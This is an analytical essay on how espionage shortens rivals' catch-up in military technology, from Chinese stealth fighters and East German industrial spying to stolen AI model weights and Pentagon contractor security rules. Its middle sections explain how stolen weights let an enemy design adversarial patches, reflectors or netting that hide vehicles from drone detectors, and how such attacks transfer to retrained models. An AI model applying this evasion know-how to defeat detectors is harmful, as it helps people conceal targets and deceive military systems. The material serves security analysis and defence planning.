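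The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the main barriers to the spread of military innovations are the cost of a new weapon and the changes an armed force has to make to use it. Gilli and Gilli quote him as saying that specific technologies are not difficult to copy, and that links with civilian industry could make military technology increasingly "lootable". They respond by asking why any state would pay to invent weapons if copying were easy. They also point to Google and Microsoft, which struggled to match Apple's phones and tablets. That is an odd example, since phones running Google's Android system outsell Apple's worldwide. The two sides continued the dispute in a 2019 exchange (Horowitz and colleagues) in the journal that had published the original article.

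Other critics accept that copying is hard but think theft made it much easier. Lewis (2014), in *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, told a congressional commission that without espionage China would probably have needed years longer to produce a stealth fighter. His account also suggests how China overcame its lack of tacit knowledge. Western aircraft makers with plants in China had taught workers there about tolerances and welding, so Chinese engineers could make sense of stolen files. The files included contractors' databases of design changes, test results and solutions to production problems. Ordinary engineering records therefore contain some of the experience that Gilli and Gilli treat as existing only in people's heads, and intruders have copied it.

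Estimates of how much time espionage saved China are rough, because they depend on a guess about how far China would have got unaided. James Anderson, a former acting head of policy at the Pentagon, said espionage had made the J-20 fighter more advanced than it would otherwise have been, as The Aviationist reported in 2023. Matt McInnis of the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, thought that Russian help and espionage together had cut China's lag from 20 or 30 years to 10 or 15. According to MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), China owes most of its current military capabilities to absorbing foreign technology, though the difficulty of copying advanced systems limits the strategy. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, counts purchases and partnerships as well as theft.

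### China's aircraft in 2025 and 2026

Gilli and Gilli's evidence ends in early 2019, when China had built about 50 J-20s at most. According to Newdick's *How Many J-20 Mighty Dragon Fighters Does China Actually Have?* (2026), the fleet has grown quickly since then. China does not publish totals, so outsiders estimate the fleet's size from photographs and satellite images.

| Date | J-20s | Basis |
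|---|---|---|
| End of 2019 | About 50 | Western estimate, probably including early test aircraft |
| Late 2022 | At least 200 | Construction numbers visible on aircraft |
| Mid-2024 | About 195 | Satellite images of air bases |
| Autumn 2025 | 300 | Serial number on one aircraft |
| Mid-2026 | About 500 | Estimate by Andreas Rupprecht, a specialist in Chinese aircraft |

The last two figures don't fit well with the Royal United Services Institute's estimate that China builds about 120 a year, which would have added only about 100 aircraft in that time. Even at that rate, the fleet would have reached about 400, more than twice the US Air Force's 185 F-22s.

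The J-20 now flies on Chinese engines. The Aviationist (2025) reported in September that the WS-15, which the J-20's designers had wanted from the start, had entered serial production or was about to. The site doubted that the WS-15 matched the best Western engines in performance or materials. 19FortyFive cites a view that Chinese jet engines may last only a quarter as long as Western ones, but nobody outside China has the overhaul records to check this.

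China has developed another stealth fighter, the J-35, from the J-31, with versions for aircraft carriers and land bases. The air force flew its version over a parade in Beijing in September 2025, according to Janes, the defence publisher. Shenyang Aircraft Corporation, which makes the J-35, has opened a new assembly plant for fifth-generation fighters, according to Asia Society's *PLA Watch 14* (2026).

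Observers most often compare the C-17 with China's Y-20 transport. China had approved the Y-20 project by 2007, before Su Bin's partners took the C-17 files, and first flew the aircraft in January 2013. The files probably came too late to settle its basic shape but in time to help with details. The first Y-20s used a Russian engine of 1970s design. A photograph published by Newdick shows that by 2026 a tanker version, the YY-20, was refuelling J-20s.

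Gilli and Gilli were right about engines. China had every kind of help, legal and illegal, but did not get the J-20's intended engine into production until about eight years after the aircraft entered service. They argued that China could not catch up cheaply and quickly, not that it would fail to catch up. They also expected American weapons to stay largely unrivalled, which looks less likely now that China is building stealth fighters by the hundred. Nobody can say how a J-20 would do against an F-22, and Anderson thought it would be hard to tell "short of actual combat".

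If theft mainly benefits a country that can nearly do the work itself, China may also have reached the point where it helps most. In December 2024 China began testing two tailless next-generation fighters, which the Pentagon expects to enter service by 2035, according to Air Data News. No country had such a fighter in service for it to copy. A file stolen today would then be worth more to Chinese engineers than the same file was in 2009.

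### What East Germany's spies were worth

The best measurement of what theft is worth comes from civilian industry. East Germany's foreign intelligence service kept an electronic index of the reports its informants sent from the West, and the index still exists. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses the flow of information recorded there from 1970 to 1989. Because the records are East Germany's own, they include thefts that the victims never noticed, which are missing from almost every other source on espionage.

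The economists measured total factor productivity, meaning how much a sector produces from a given amount of labour and capital. In its standard form it is

A = Y / (K^a × L^(1 − a)),

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and a is the weight given to capital. They worked out the gap in A between West and East Germany for each industrial sector. They then examined whether the gap narrowed more in sectors about which East Germany received more information. It did, and the result was similar when they used output per worker instead.

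By one estimate, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War without the spying. West German productivity was then 3.6 times East Germany's, according to *Fact of the Week* (2020) from ITIF, an American technology think tank. If the estimate applies to that ratio, West German productivity would have been about 4.2 times East Germany's without the spying. Twenty years of well-organised theft thus narrowed the gap but left East Germany far behind.

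ITIF, using an earlier draft of the study, put the productivity gain in electronics at 41% and the return on the programme at more than 500 to 1. That return compares €5.8 billion of benefits with only €11 million of costs, which apparently exclude what factories spent on using the information. The main estimate has also changed between versions. ITIF gives 10.3%, while Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* describes a gap that would have been 9.5% bigger without the espionage, so the size of the effect is less certain than one decimal place suggests. The estimate would also be too high if East German planners sent both spies and investment to the same favoured sectors and the statistical analysis did not fully separate their effects.

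Glitz and Meyersson found that East Germany got most of the benefit of its espionage from relatively few high-quality pieces of information, and that it gained most in sectors where it was already close to the West. Both findings fit the C-17 case, where Su Bin's knowledge of aviation let him choose files from lists thousands of pages long. They also suggest that the amount of data stolen is a poor measure of the harm done.

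### Finding weaknesses in the original

Gilli and Gilli mostly set countermeasures aside because these cancel an enemy's advantage without giving a country its own fighter. Cancelling that advantage may be enough for a country defending its own coast.

Radar is a good example. The range at which a radar can detect an aircraft grows with the fourth root of the aircraft's radar cross-section, which measures how strongly it reflects the signal:

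R ∝ σ^(1/4).

A stealth aircraft's radar cross-section varies greatly with the direction and frequency of the radar. If a defender used stolen measurements to move a radar it already owned to a place where the aircraft reflected 16 times as much, that radar would detect the aircraft from twice as far away. Files on the aircraft's own radar and engines could similarly help a defender estimate how far the pilot can see and how visible the exhaust is to a heat-seeking missile.

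Officials and their advisers have described this danger in general terms. The Defense Science Board's task force thought stolen data shortened the development of countermeasures by years. Lewis said thefts from American missile defence and aircraft programmes had allowed China "to try to develop countermeasures", but did not say that it had succeeded. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), Chinese cyberespionage can itself threaten American operations by extracting sensitive information about them. None of these statements includes an example of an aircraft that has become easier to detect or shoot down.

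The public has almost no way to check claims about how much stolen aircraft data helped those who took it. The owner seldom knows exactly which files it lost, a successful thief hides the result, and the real test of the data's value would be a war. The people making the claims may also be biased, since a service defending its record may play down a loss that another office cites when asking for money.

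The clearest public example comes from spying in the opposite direction. Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a radar design institute in Moscow, photographed secret documents for the CIA from 1979 until his arrest in 1985. A CIA history credits the documents with making the US Air Force reverse its plans for an electronics package on the F-15 fighter. The United States benefited without having to build a Soviet radar. Outsiders know about this only because the Soviet Union caught and executed Tolkachev and the CIA later published an account, which it had some interest in making impressive.

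Losing an aircraft to enemy fire doesn't prove that its data was stolen. The Serbian battery that shot down an F-117 in 1999 used a Soviet missile system designed in the 1950s, and its crew relied mainly on careful tactics. Nobody has shown that they had stolen data.

### The argument applied to AI

Model weights remove the main obstacle that Gilli and Gilli describe. In War on the Rocks they quote the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". The people who label drone footage can't fully explain how they tell a tank under netting from a hedge. Training turns many thousands of their decisions into a file of numbers. Anyone with the file and the code to run it can use that skill without understanding it. Copying the file also avoids the problem of manufacturing tolerances, because every number in the copy is identical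 to the original.

Building the next model still depends on engineers who know which data to collect and which training runs to abandon, and a stolen model file does not contain that knowledge. The East German result probably holds for this sort of knowledge, and a country close to the frontier gains most from it. Finished weights are more useful to a country that is well behind. A stolen vehicle detector might find 85% of vehicles with its original cameras but only 75% with the thief's. A militia that had no detector could then find 75% of vehicles, while a state whose own detector already finds 74% would gain one percentage point.

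The loss of accuracy in that example occurs because a detector learns what vehicles look like through certain cameras at certain heights. A thief with cheaper cameras or lower-flying drones will get worse results until it retrains the model on its own footage. Retraining from stolen weights usually takes far fewer examples than starting from nothing, so this obstacle is much smaller than the lack of an engine factory.

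The list of vehicles a detector can recognise may be a bigger problem for the thief. An American detector meant for a war with China would be trained to find Chinese vehicles, which China has little need to find. To find American vehicles, China would have to collect and label footage of them, which is most of the work of building a detector. A stolen fighter design, by contrast, would be useful to any air force. Copying a detector makes more sense where both sides use similar equipment, as Russia and Ukraine do with their Soviet tanks, or where the thief and the owner share an enemy.

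In *Why China has not Caught up yet*, Gilli and Gilli predicted that integrating AI into weapons would take countries heavy investment across many disciplines and much trial and error. Horowitz now comes close to agreeing. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, he endorsed another speaker's view that the most important military uses of AI lie in coordinating a whole force, for example by combining phone records, radio signals and satellite and radar images into one picture for commanders. A thief who takes one model from such a system lacks the feeds that supply it, the links to the units that act on its output, and staff who know when to distrust it. Su Bin's hackers were in a similar position with part of an aircraft, though a single detector would be useful on its own.

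A stolen model also goes out of date unless somebody retrains it, so the thief must steal again or collect its own new data. A country that can collect that data could probably have built its own detector.

A strong state therefore has little reason to steal a vehicle detector in order to copy it. China would learn little about building detectors from an American one that finds Chinese tanks, but it would have good reason to study which of its tanks the detector misses.

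## How far a stolen model helps to deceive the one in service

An army can paint its tanks or cover them with nets to hide them from a drone's detector, but without a copy of the detector it has to guess whether the disguise will work. With a copy, it can photograph the disguised tanks, run the pictures through the model and adjust the disguise until the model no longer detects them. How well the disguise then works on the battlefield depends on how closely the copy matches the model aboard the drone. Researchers have measured this many times on digital pictures but only a few times outdoors.

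### Why the weights help

Consider a detector much simpler than any real one, which multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

A simple detector multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight, adds up the results to get a score s, and reports a vehicle if s is high enough. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. Somebody who does not know the weights changes each pixel by 0.03, up or down at random. Most of the changes cancel out, so s typically moves by only about 0.03 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.03. Somebody who knows the weights can choose the direction of each change so that it lowers s, which then falls by 0.03 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 3. This is a hundred times the typical random change, although each pixel has changed by the same amount.

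A real detector has many layers, so the influence of one pixel depends on the rest of the picture. The gradient, rather than a fixed weight, measures this influence, and anyone who has the model's weights can calculate it.

The same arithmetic explains why a disguise made against one model often fools another. Researchers call this transfer. Suppose a second model's weights are the same size as the first's but have the same sign for only 60% of the pixels. The informed changes then lower the second model's score at 60% of the pixels and raise it at 40%, so it falls by 20% of 3, or 0.6. That is still 20 times the effect of random changes, even though the attacker never saw the second model. Models that learn the same task from similar pictures usually agree to some extent, because the same features of a truck are useful to all of them.

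Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, tested many kinds of model and found that transfer depends mainly on how easily the target is fooled in general and how complex the attacker's surrogate is. A very complex surrogate tends to pick up quirks that other models lack. Suciu and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, criticised studies that assumed the attacker had either full knowledge or a fixed minimum. They described partial knowledge along several dimensions, including the training examples, the learning method and which features of an input the attacker can change. An enemy trying to fool the vehicle detector might have half the training footage and no weights, and be able to repaint a truck but not the field around it.

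Hardening a model means training it on attacked pictures. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports a test on 2,000 photographs in which attacks prepared on hardened models did more damage to other models than attacks prepared on ordinary ones. If that holds for aerial detectors, the weights of a hardened detector would be more useful than those of an ordinary one to a thief who wants to fool the detector that replaces it.

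### Success at different levels of knowledge

RAND ran the most direct comparison for the Pentagon. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) trained a small model to sort tiny photographs into ten classes, such as cars, ships and dogs. They then attacked it five times, giving the attacker different information each time. An attacker without the weights had to train a surrogate model. If the attacker also lacked the architecture, they guessed the wrong one, and if they lacked the training data, they gathered other pictures. The table converts the study's percentages into numbers of pictures.

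| What the attacker has | Pictures recognised, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| No attack | 730 |
| Weights and architecture | 80 |
| Training data and architecture | 100 |
| Training data only | 160 |
| Architecture only | 150 |
| None of these | 180 |

An attacker who had stolen nothing hid 550 pictures that the model would otherwise have recognised. Stealing the weights let the attacker hide another 100, and stealing the training data and architecture together, another 80. The difference between having only the data and having only the architecture is too small to be meaningful.

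These figures probably understate the value of theft. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the pictures in this collection were so alike that any surrogate ended up close to the target. The attacker could also alter every pixel, which is impossible with a real truck, and that much freedom helps even an attacker without inside knowledge do well. When Zhang's team blurred that attacker's training pictures to imitate a different camera, the target model recognised 200 pictures instead of 180.

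A much larger study, *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026), found more difference between surrogates. It covered 60 models trained to spot faked faces, using six architectures and five training datasets, and tested attacks prepared on each model against all the others. With AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, the average surrogate fooled the target on 7% of the fakes that the target had originally caught. With a method that allows for small rotations, shifts and noise, the figure was 20%.

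Which similarity between the models helped most depended on the attack method. Sharing the exact architecture raised AutoAttack's success by 22 percentage points. With the other method, sharing training data added 19 points, and sharing the general images used to pretrain the model added 21. Aerial images always contain shifts and noise, so the second method is probably the better guide to disguising vehicles. An enemy may not need to steal the pretraining images, because many developers use the same public collections.

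The averages don't show what an attacker with many surrogates might do. Mamede and colleagues found that for 64% of the fakes, at least one attack from at least one surrogate worked, even after they excluded every surrogate with the target's architecture or its complete training data. This figure is an upper limit, since an enemy would have to know in advance which attack would work, but it shows that testing with one surrogate makes a model look safer than it is.

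An attacker who has only a model's outputs can do well if they can query the model. Zhang and colleagues describe a published attack on speaker-recognition systems that used only the systems' outputs. It succeeded in 70% to 100% of tests with sound played aloud, though in a quiet room with the loudspeaker next to the microphone. Its success rate was 34% to 68% when carried over to other models. None of these studies measures an outputs-only attack on an aerial detector, and an enemy who can only watch how a drone reacts to parked trucks would collect outputs very slowly.

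### Vehicles, radar and road signs

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) covers the case closest to the vehicle detector. Woo and Lee trained a published architecture to find cars from above, then used full knowledge of its weights to design patterns that would hide the cars. They scored the detector by mean average precision, which measures from 0 to 100 how well it finds objects and places boxes around them. The detector scored 56 without an attack and 6 when a designed pattern was digitally added to the car's roof.

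A random pattern in the same place cut it to 20. So 36 of the 50 points lost came from covering the roof with something unusual, which requires no theft, and the other 14 came from having the weights. The weights mattered more when measured by the detector's confidence, which fell by 73% on average with the designed pattern and 29% with the random one.

They then printed patterns about 1.2 metres long, put them on three cars and filmed the cars from about 40 metres up beside a street and 60 metres up over a car park. By the street, roof patterns cut the detector's confidence to between 20% and 34% of its normal level. Over the car park, one result was as high as 75%. The software misses a car only if its confidence falls below a set threshold. The owner can lower that threshold to catch more disguised vehicles, but will get more false alarms. The tests compared patterned cars with bare ones,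 so they don't show how much of the drop came from the pattern's design and how much from covering the roof.

The evidence for radar comes entirely from simulation. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, calculated where to put small metal reflectors on and around a tank so that software would misidentify it in a radar image, even if nobody on the ground knew the radar's viewing direction. With four reflectors and full knowledge of the model, they made it misidentify the tank 69% of the time. They found no validated in-flight test of such an attack.

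Road signs provide the best test of attackers who know nothing about the real product. *DARTS* (2018) reported drive-by tests in which the best altered signs, prepared on one laboratory model, fooled a second laboratory model about 97% of the time. Commercial cars were much harder to fool. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) describes 30 pairings of a published attack with a commercial system, of which 28 had no effect and two worked every time. An attacker without the product could not have known which two would work, but one with a stolen copy could have found out in an afternoon.

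However, printed patterns can still deceive models they were not prepared on. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that patterns prepared on two detectors substantially degraded the performance of others, and that the effect persisted in real scenes.

### What retraining takes away

The measurements suggest that a stolen model loses much less of its value when the owner replaces it than computer security advice often assumes. Raff and colleagues argued that a company's stolen model does lose its value once replaced.

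In *Post-breach Recovery*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022) studied what an owner can do after a model leaks. They trained many versions of each model on four tasks, including recognising faces and skin cancers. Every version had the same architecture and main training data, but was trained from scratch and also learned from its own set of unrelated pictures. Attacks prepared on a leaked version succeeded 97.2% of the time against that version and 86.6% of the time against the next one, so replacing the model cut the attacker's success rate by only about a ninth. These attacks had to produce one particular wrong answer, which is harder than producing any wrong answer, so a disguise that only has to hide a truck would probably carry over to the replacement at least as well.

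RAND's figures can be read in the same way, although Zhang and colleagues did not test retraining. Their surrogate with the stolen data and architecture differed from the target only in its random starting point, and an old version differs from a restarted one in the same way. The table above then shows roughly what an owner gains by each kind of change after losing the weights:

- If the owner changes nothing, the thief hides 100 more pictures in every 1,000 than an attacker who has stolen nothing (180 − 80).
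- If the owner restarts training with the same data and architecture, the thief hides 80 more (180 − 100).
- If the owner keeps the architecture but replaces the data, the thief hides 30 more (180 − 150).
- If the owner keeps the data but changes the architecture, the thief hides 20 more (180 − 160).
- If the owner replaces both, the thief has no advantage left.

Suppose an enemy steals the weights in January, and the owner restarts training every three months and adopts new footage and a new architecture after two years. On these figures, the thief has its full advantage for at most three months and four fifths of it for the remaining 21 months. The figures come from one small model, and the middle cases might rank differently with another.

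In practice the advantage may shrink even more slowly, because engineers often continue training from the old weights instead of restarting. The new version begins as an exact copy of the stolen one. Small additions of data also change little. If a detector trained on a million frames gets 50,000 more to cover a new vehicle or a snowy winter, 95% of its training data is unchanged.

Old and new versions share errors because they learn from the same examples. If the footage shows trucks mostly on roads, each version will learn to treat a road as evidence of a truck and will be worse at finding trucks in woods. Woo and Lee provide some evidence that detectors rely on surroundings. Patterns placed on the ground around a car, without touching it, cut the detector's score from 56 to 7, almost as much as patterns on the roof did, though the ground patterns worked less well outdoors. Restarting training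 from different random numbers doesn't add examples of trucks in woods to the footage.

Researchers have tried to train models that do not share errors. Shan and colleagues adapted two such methods and found that an owner could recover from about one theft, on average, before attacks on the next version succeeded more than 20% of the time. Some of the resulting models were also clearly less accurate. Giving every version a different architecture and training procedure raised the average by less than 0.2 thefts, whereas RAND's figures suggest that changing the architecture has a large benefit. The two experiments used different models and attacks, so the effect of a new architecture is uncertain.

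Their own solution is to detect disguises, on the assumption that they will transfer. A disguise prepared on a stolen version fits that version slightly better than the new one, so software can run each picture through both and flag a suspicious gap. After one theft this caught over 99% of the attacks but also flagged 5% of genuine pictures, and owners could recover from at least seven thefts on average. After seven thefts, the checks increased one model's processing time from 5 to 35 milliseconds per picture, which matters on a small drone. The owner must also know which versions have leaked, and the owners in the known espionage cases often didn't know for years. An owner could treat every retired version as stolen, but would then have to run all of them on each picture.

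Retraining works much better against a disguise that the owner has already seen. In Zhang and colleagues' radar simulation, a reflector placed on each vehicle cut a detector's score from 57 to 32. After they retrained the detector on images that included the reflectors, it scored 56. They expected such a fix to take days to weeks to develop and hours to send out. Noticing the problem takes longest, because a hidden vehicle produces no alarm to investigate. They wrote that noticing it depends partly on luck.

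### Doubts about deception in the field

RAND concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies. Its strongest evidence is an outdoor trial in which Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep around a desert property while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They designed patterns to defeat three detectors, with full knowledge of each. The patterns cut detection almost to zero when applied digitally. When printed on the Jeep, they affected the detectors only if the drone was below about 100 feet, because the camera could not resolve the pattern from higher up.

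They concluded that hiding something from a distant surveillance aircraft might take a pattern the size of a football field, which is too large for a moving vehicle. They also calculated that, even if a disguise worked in 99% of video frames, a camera taking 30 frames a second would still detect the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. That calculation assumes the result in each frame is independent of the others. Consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so a disguise that works in one will usually work in the next, and the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer.

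The height limit also depends on the camera and the size of the pattern. Woo and Lee's patterns still had an effect from 40 and 60 metres, or about 130 and 200 feet. RAND's doubts therefore apply more to aircraft that watch from kilometres away than to small attack drones, which end their flight a few metres from the target, where their cameras get a clear view of any pattern on it.

RAND also recommends combining sensors, because a printed pattern that fools a camera does not affect a radar. Combining them well is difficult. Zhang and colleagues describe the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had a camera, radar and a laser scanner, but its software reclassified the woman at least six times in 5.6 seconds and discarded her track each time.

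Simple changes to a recording can fool a model more often than a calculated attack. In a RAND test, software identified the speaker correctly in 82% of recorded voice clips. An attack calculated from a model's gradients cut this to 70%, added static cut it to 56%, and a slight reduction in the sampling rate, which a listener would not notice, cut it to 32%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers had designed the calculated attack against a different type of model, one that turns speech into text. But a force in the field would often have to use an attack designed against a different model too.

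According to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, Apruzzese and colleagues argue that the most practical attacks are blind changes to the input, which require no knowledge of the model. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) points out that earlier reviews of evasion attacks ignored how often deployed models change. Raff and colleagues reviewed published examples of supposedly real attacks, and one of their categories consists of tests by academics with no malicious purpose, where it is unclear who would want to carry out the attack.

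Intruders may also prefer to interfere with the model directly. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) notes that, for an attacker who already has network access, ordinary hacking of an AI system is often more practical than calculating a deceptive input. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) calls strong cyber defence the US Air Force's first line of defence against probably most such attacks.

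This evidence casts more doubt on elaborate patterns than on the value of a stolen model. A thief can use a copy without calculating a pattern, by photographing its own trucks under ordinary nets, at different angles and in different weather, and seeing which ones the detector misses. In Woo and Lee's tests, a meaningless pattern on the roof lowered the detector's score by 36 points, and simulated bad weather alone lowered it by 22. An enemy without the model would have to guess which cheap measure works best, but one with a copy can test them and buy more of the netting that works.

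Nobody has publicly measured how much a stolen model helps to deceive the one in service outdoors. Attackers had full knowledge in the Jeep trial and in Woo and Lee's trial, and none in the tests on commercial cars. Until a published trial compares the two conditions, the nearest thing to an estimate is the extra 100 pictures in 1,000 from RAND's small model.

### The worst part to lose

Stolen weights do the most damage while the model is in service, because only they let an enemy test a disguise against that exact model. The enemy loses this full advantage when the owner replaces the model, which may take weeks or months. Against the replacement, the stolen copy still works nearly as well as a surrogate trained on the stolen data, as long as the owner keeps the same footage and architecture.

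Over the life of a programme, losing the training data is probably worse than losing the weights. Each new version learns from the same collection, so a thief who has it can train surrogates for all of them without breaking in again. The thief can also train surrogates with many different architectures, and in the study of fake faces the best of many surrogates did far better than the average one. The labels in the stolen data would also point to the vehicles on which the detector is probably weakest. A thief who has only the weights could use the stolen model to label new footage and train surrogates on that, but they would need the footage, and the surrogates would learn the model's mistakes too. RAND advised the Pentagon to protect the weights and the training data first.

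The data stays useful until the owner has replaced most of it, which could take years for footage of a war. Radar data may stay useful longest. Lemeire and colleagues note that good labelled radar pictures are scarce, because they are expensive to collect and many collections are confidential. That scarcity would make it hard for an enemy without such pictures to train a good surrogate, and for the owner to replace any that were lost.

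The architecture is the least damaging part to lose. In RAND's test, an attacker who had only the architecture hid just 30 more pictures in 1,000, and many builders use a published one. It is more useful to an enemy that already has the data, since an attacker with both hid 80.

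## Whether better protection lengthens the time

Since intruders copied the F-35 files, the Pentagon has tightened its rules for contractors, and commercial AI laboratories have gained their own security scale. There is little direct evidence that either has made theft rarer, because nobody has published a comparison of losses at firms that follow the rules and firms that don't. The next best evidence is whether the rules would have stopped the known thefts and how many firms follow them.

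### What contractors have to do

Since the end of 2017, a standard contract clause has required American defence firms that hold controlled unclassified information to follow NIST SP 800-171, a list of security requirements. The version the Pentagon enforces has 110. A firm must fix known software flaws promptly, log what its users do, restrict USB drives, limit employees to the files they need, and require a second proof of identity besides a password. It must also report a cyber incident within 72 hours.

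These requirements address the known break-ins fairly well. The small Australian subcontractor had left a known flaw unfixed and used one administrator password across its machines. A second login check would have made that password much less useful to the intruder. The requirements protect less against an insider such as Chi Mak, who had written some of the documents himself.

Hackers took the Sea Dragon files in January and February 2018, just after the deadline for contractors to comply with the security rules. Nobody has said whether the Navy's contractor had complied, so the theft shows only that setting a deadline did not protect the files, not whether compliance would have.

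The Pentagon designed the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check that contractors follow its cybersecurity rules, after years of mostly taking their word for it. Level 1 covers basic precautions. Level 2 follows NIST SP 800-171 (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*). Level 3, for the most sensitive programmes, adds 24 requirements aimed at state hackers. For a full Level 2 certificate, an outside assessor verifies all 110 requirements. The firm then reaffirms its compliance every year and is reassessed every three years, according to Brillient (2026), a contractor that passed in November.

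The Pentagon planned to introduce the scheme in yearly phases. Phase 1 began on 10 November 2025 and relies on firms to assess themselves. Phase 2 would have made outside assessment a condition of many contracts from 10 November 2026.

### The suspension of outside checks

The Pentagon suspended Phase 2 on 13 July 2026. In *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), Pentagon officials blamed the scheme's costs for driving innovative firms out of defence work. Firms must still assess themselves and protect the data, and the government will inspect some of them.

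Michael Duffey, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, told contracting officers to leave the outside and government assessments out of new contracts. He also told them to remove the assessments from existing contracts at the next renewal or routine amendment, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026).

The complaints about cost have some basis. Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company, told a House subcommittee in November that he had received a quote of just under $200,000, or almost $40,000 per employee, to prepare for a Level 2 assessment, pay the assessor and fix whatever stood in the way of passing (MeriTalk, *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*).

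The Pentagon also had too few assessors, with about 100 when it needed thousands, according to experts cited by Host (2026) in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*. When the Pentagon issued its rule in 2024, it estimated that more than 76,000 firms would need outside assessment. If 100 assessors had to cover all of these firms every three years, each assessor would have to complete about 255 assessments a year, or about one every working day.

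More than half of the roughly 1,100 responses to the Pentagon's request for comments supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, also reasonably wants the scheme to depend less on point-in-time assessments, since an assessor sees the network for only a few days and an intruder could attack at any time in the next three years. By late October her task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The pause was still in force in mid-November.

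Most firms seem to have kept working towards certification despite the Phase 2 pause. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports a Redspin survey in which 78.2% of contractors were still working towards certification or already had it at Level 2, while 21.9% had delayed or slowed down. Redspin sells CMMC assessments, and firms that answer its survey probably care more about security than most. Large contractors may have more influence than the Pentagon on whether firms continue, because only 23.3% of them said they were relaxing the requirement for their subcontractors.

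### What firms declare and what they do

Self-assessment has a poor record. In a 2019 audit, the Pentagon's inspector general found that contractors did not consistently carry out the required measures. Some neglected basic precautions, such as a second login check or strong passwords. The auditors also concluded that the Pentagon did not know how much of its information contractors held. In 2023 the inspector general's office reviewed five of its audits and found much the same weaknesses.

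The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at the Pentagon's own networks in 2022. The military services and agencies, also reporting on themselves, said they met between 70% and 79% of the CMMC requirements on their systems for controlled unclassified information.

In November 2026, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million to settle allegations that they claimed payment from January 2018 to October 2024 while knowing that they fell short of security rules. The Justice Department accused them of lacking security plans for much of that time, submitting inaccurate assessments and, from 2023, storing engineering documents with a cloud provider without checking that it met the security standard. If the allegations are right, the Pentagon relied on bad information about the companies' security for almost seven years. The Legal 500's *DOJ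 Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) notes that the government identified no specific theft.

Partial compliance matters because a thief needs only one copy. The earlier estimate started with ten holders, each with a 3% annual risk from hackers, and insiders added 0.02 a year. A generous guess is that the full set of security measures would cut a firm's risk tenfold.

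| Firms that follow the rules | Total annual rate | Median time to exposure |
|---|---|---|
| None of ten | 10 × 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.32 | 2.2 years |
| Eight of ten | 8 × 0.003 + 2 × 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.104 | 6.7 years |
| All ten | 10 × 0.003 + 0.02 = 0.05 | 14 years |

The first eight firms to follow the rules add about four and a half years to the median time a design stays secret, and the last two add about seven. This supports outside checks, at least for firms that hold something worth stealing. It also supports giving the file to fewer firms, since a five-person company that never receives it spends nothing on protecting it.

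### Rules written for drawings

NIST SP 800-171 protects information that the government has marked, and contractors complain that officials mark it badly. At the November hearing, Allison Giddens, who co-owns a precision manufacturer, said customers tell her to send subcontractors only the information they need. She said she can't cut up an engineering drawing without removing details the subcontractors need to make the part.

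Labelled footage is easier to divide. An agency could send each of ten labelling firms a tenth of the frames, and each firm would still have complete frames to work with. But all ten would need the full labelling instructions, and the builder has to bring the whole collection together for training.

The rules fit commercial models less well because the original weights belong to the company and exist before the Pentagon buys access, so they are not normally government information. Congress tried to close this gap in the defence authorisation act for 2026. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys, covering source code, weights, and the data and methods used to develop them. The framework must address insiders, tampering and theft, and impose the strictest measures on the most capable systems. Section 1512 calls for a department-wide policy on AI security.

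Congress wanted the Pentagon to build the new framework onto existing schemes such as CMMC, but seven months after President Trump signed the act in December 2025, the Pentagon suspended CMMC's outside checks. Unless those checks return, a laboratory could end up assessing its own protection of its model weights, as contractors already do for drawings.

The Pentagon is also considering how to let more companies into its classified networks. On 27 October 2026 its technology chief, Emil Michael, ordered a study of commercial AI and cloud services on those networks. The study will cover how vendors get accounts and reach customers' data, and whether one security approval could serve several agencies, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*. A shared approval would save time, but a mistake in it would affect every agency that relied on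 it.

### Five levels for weights

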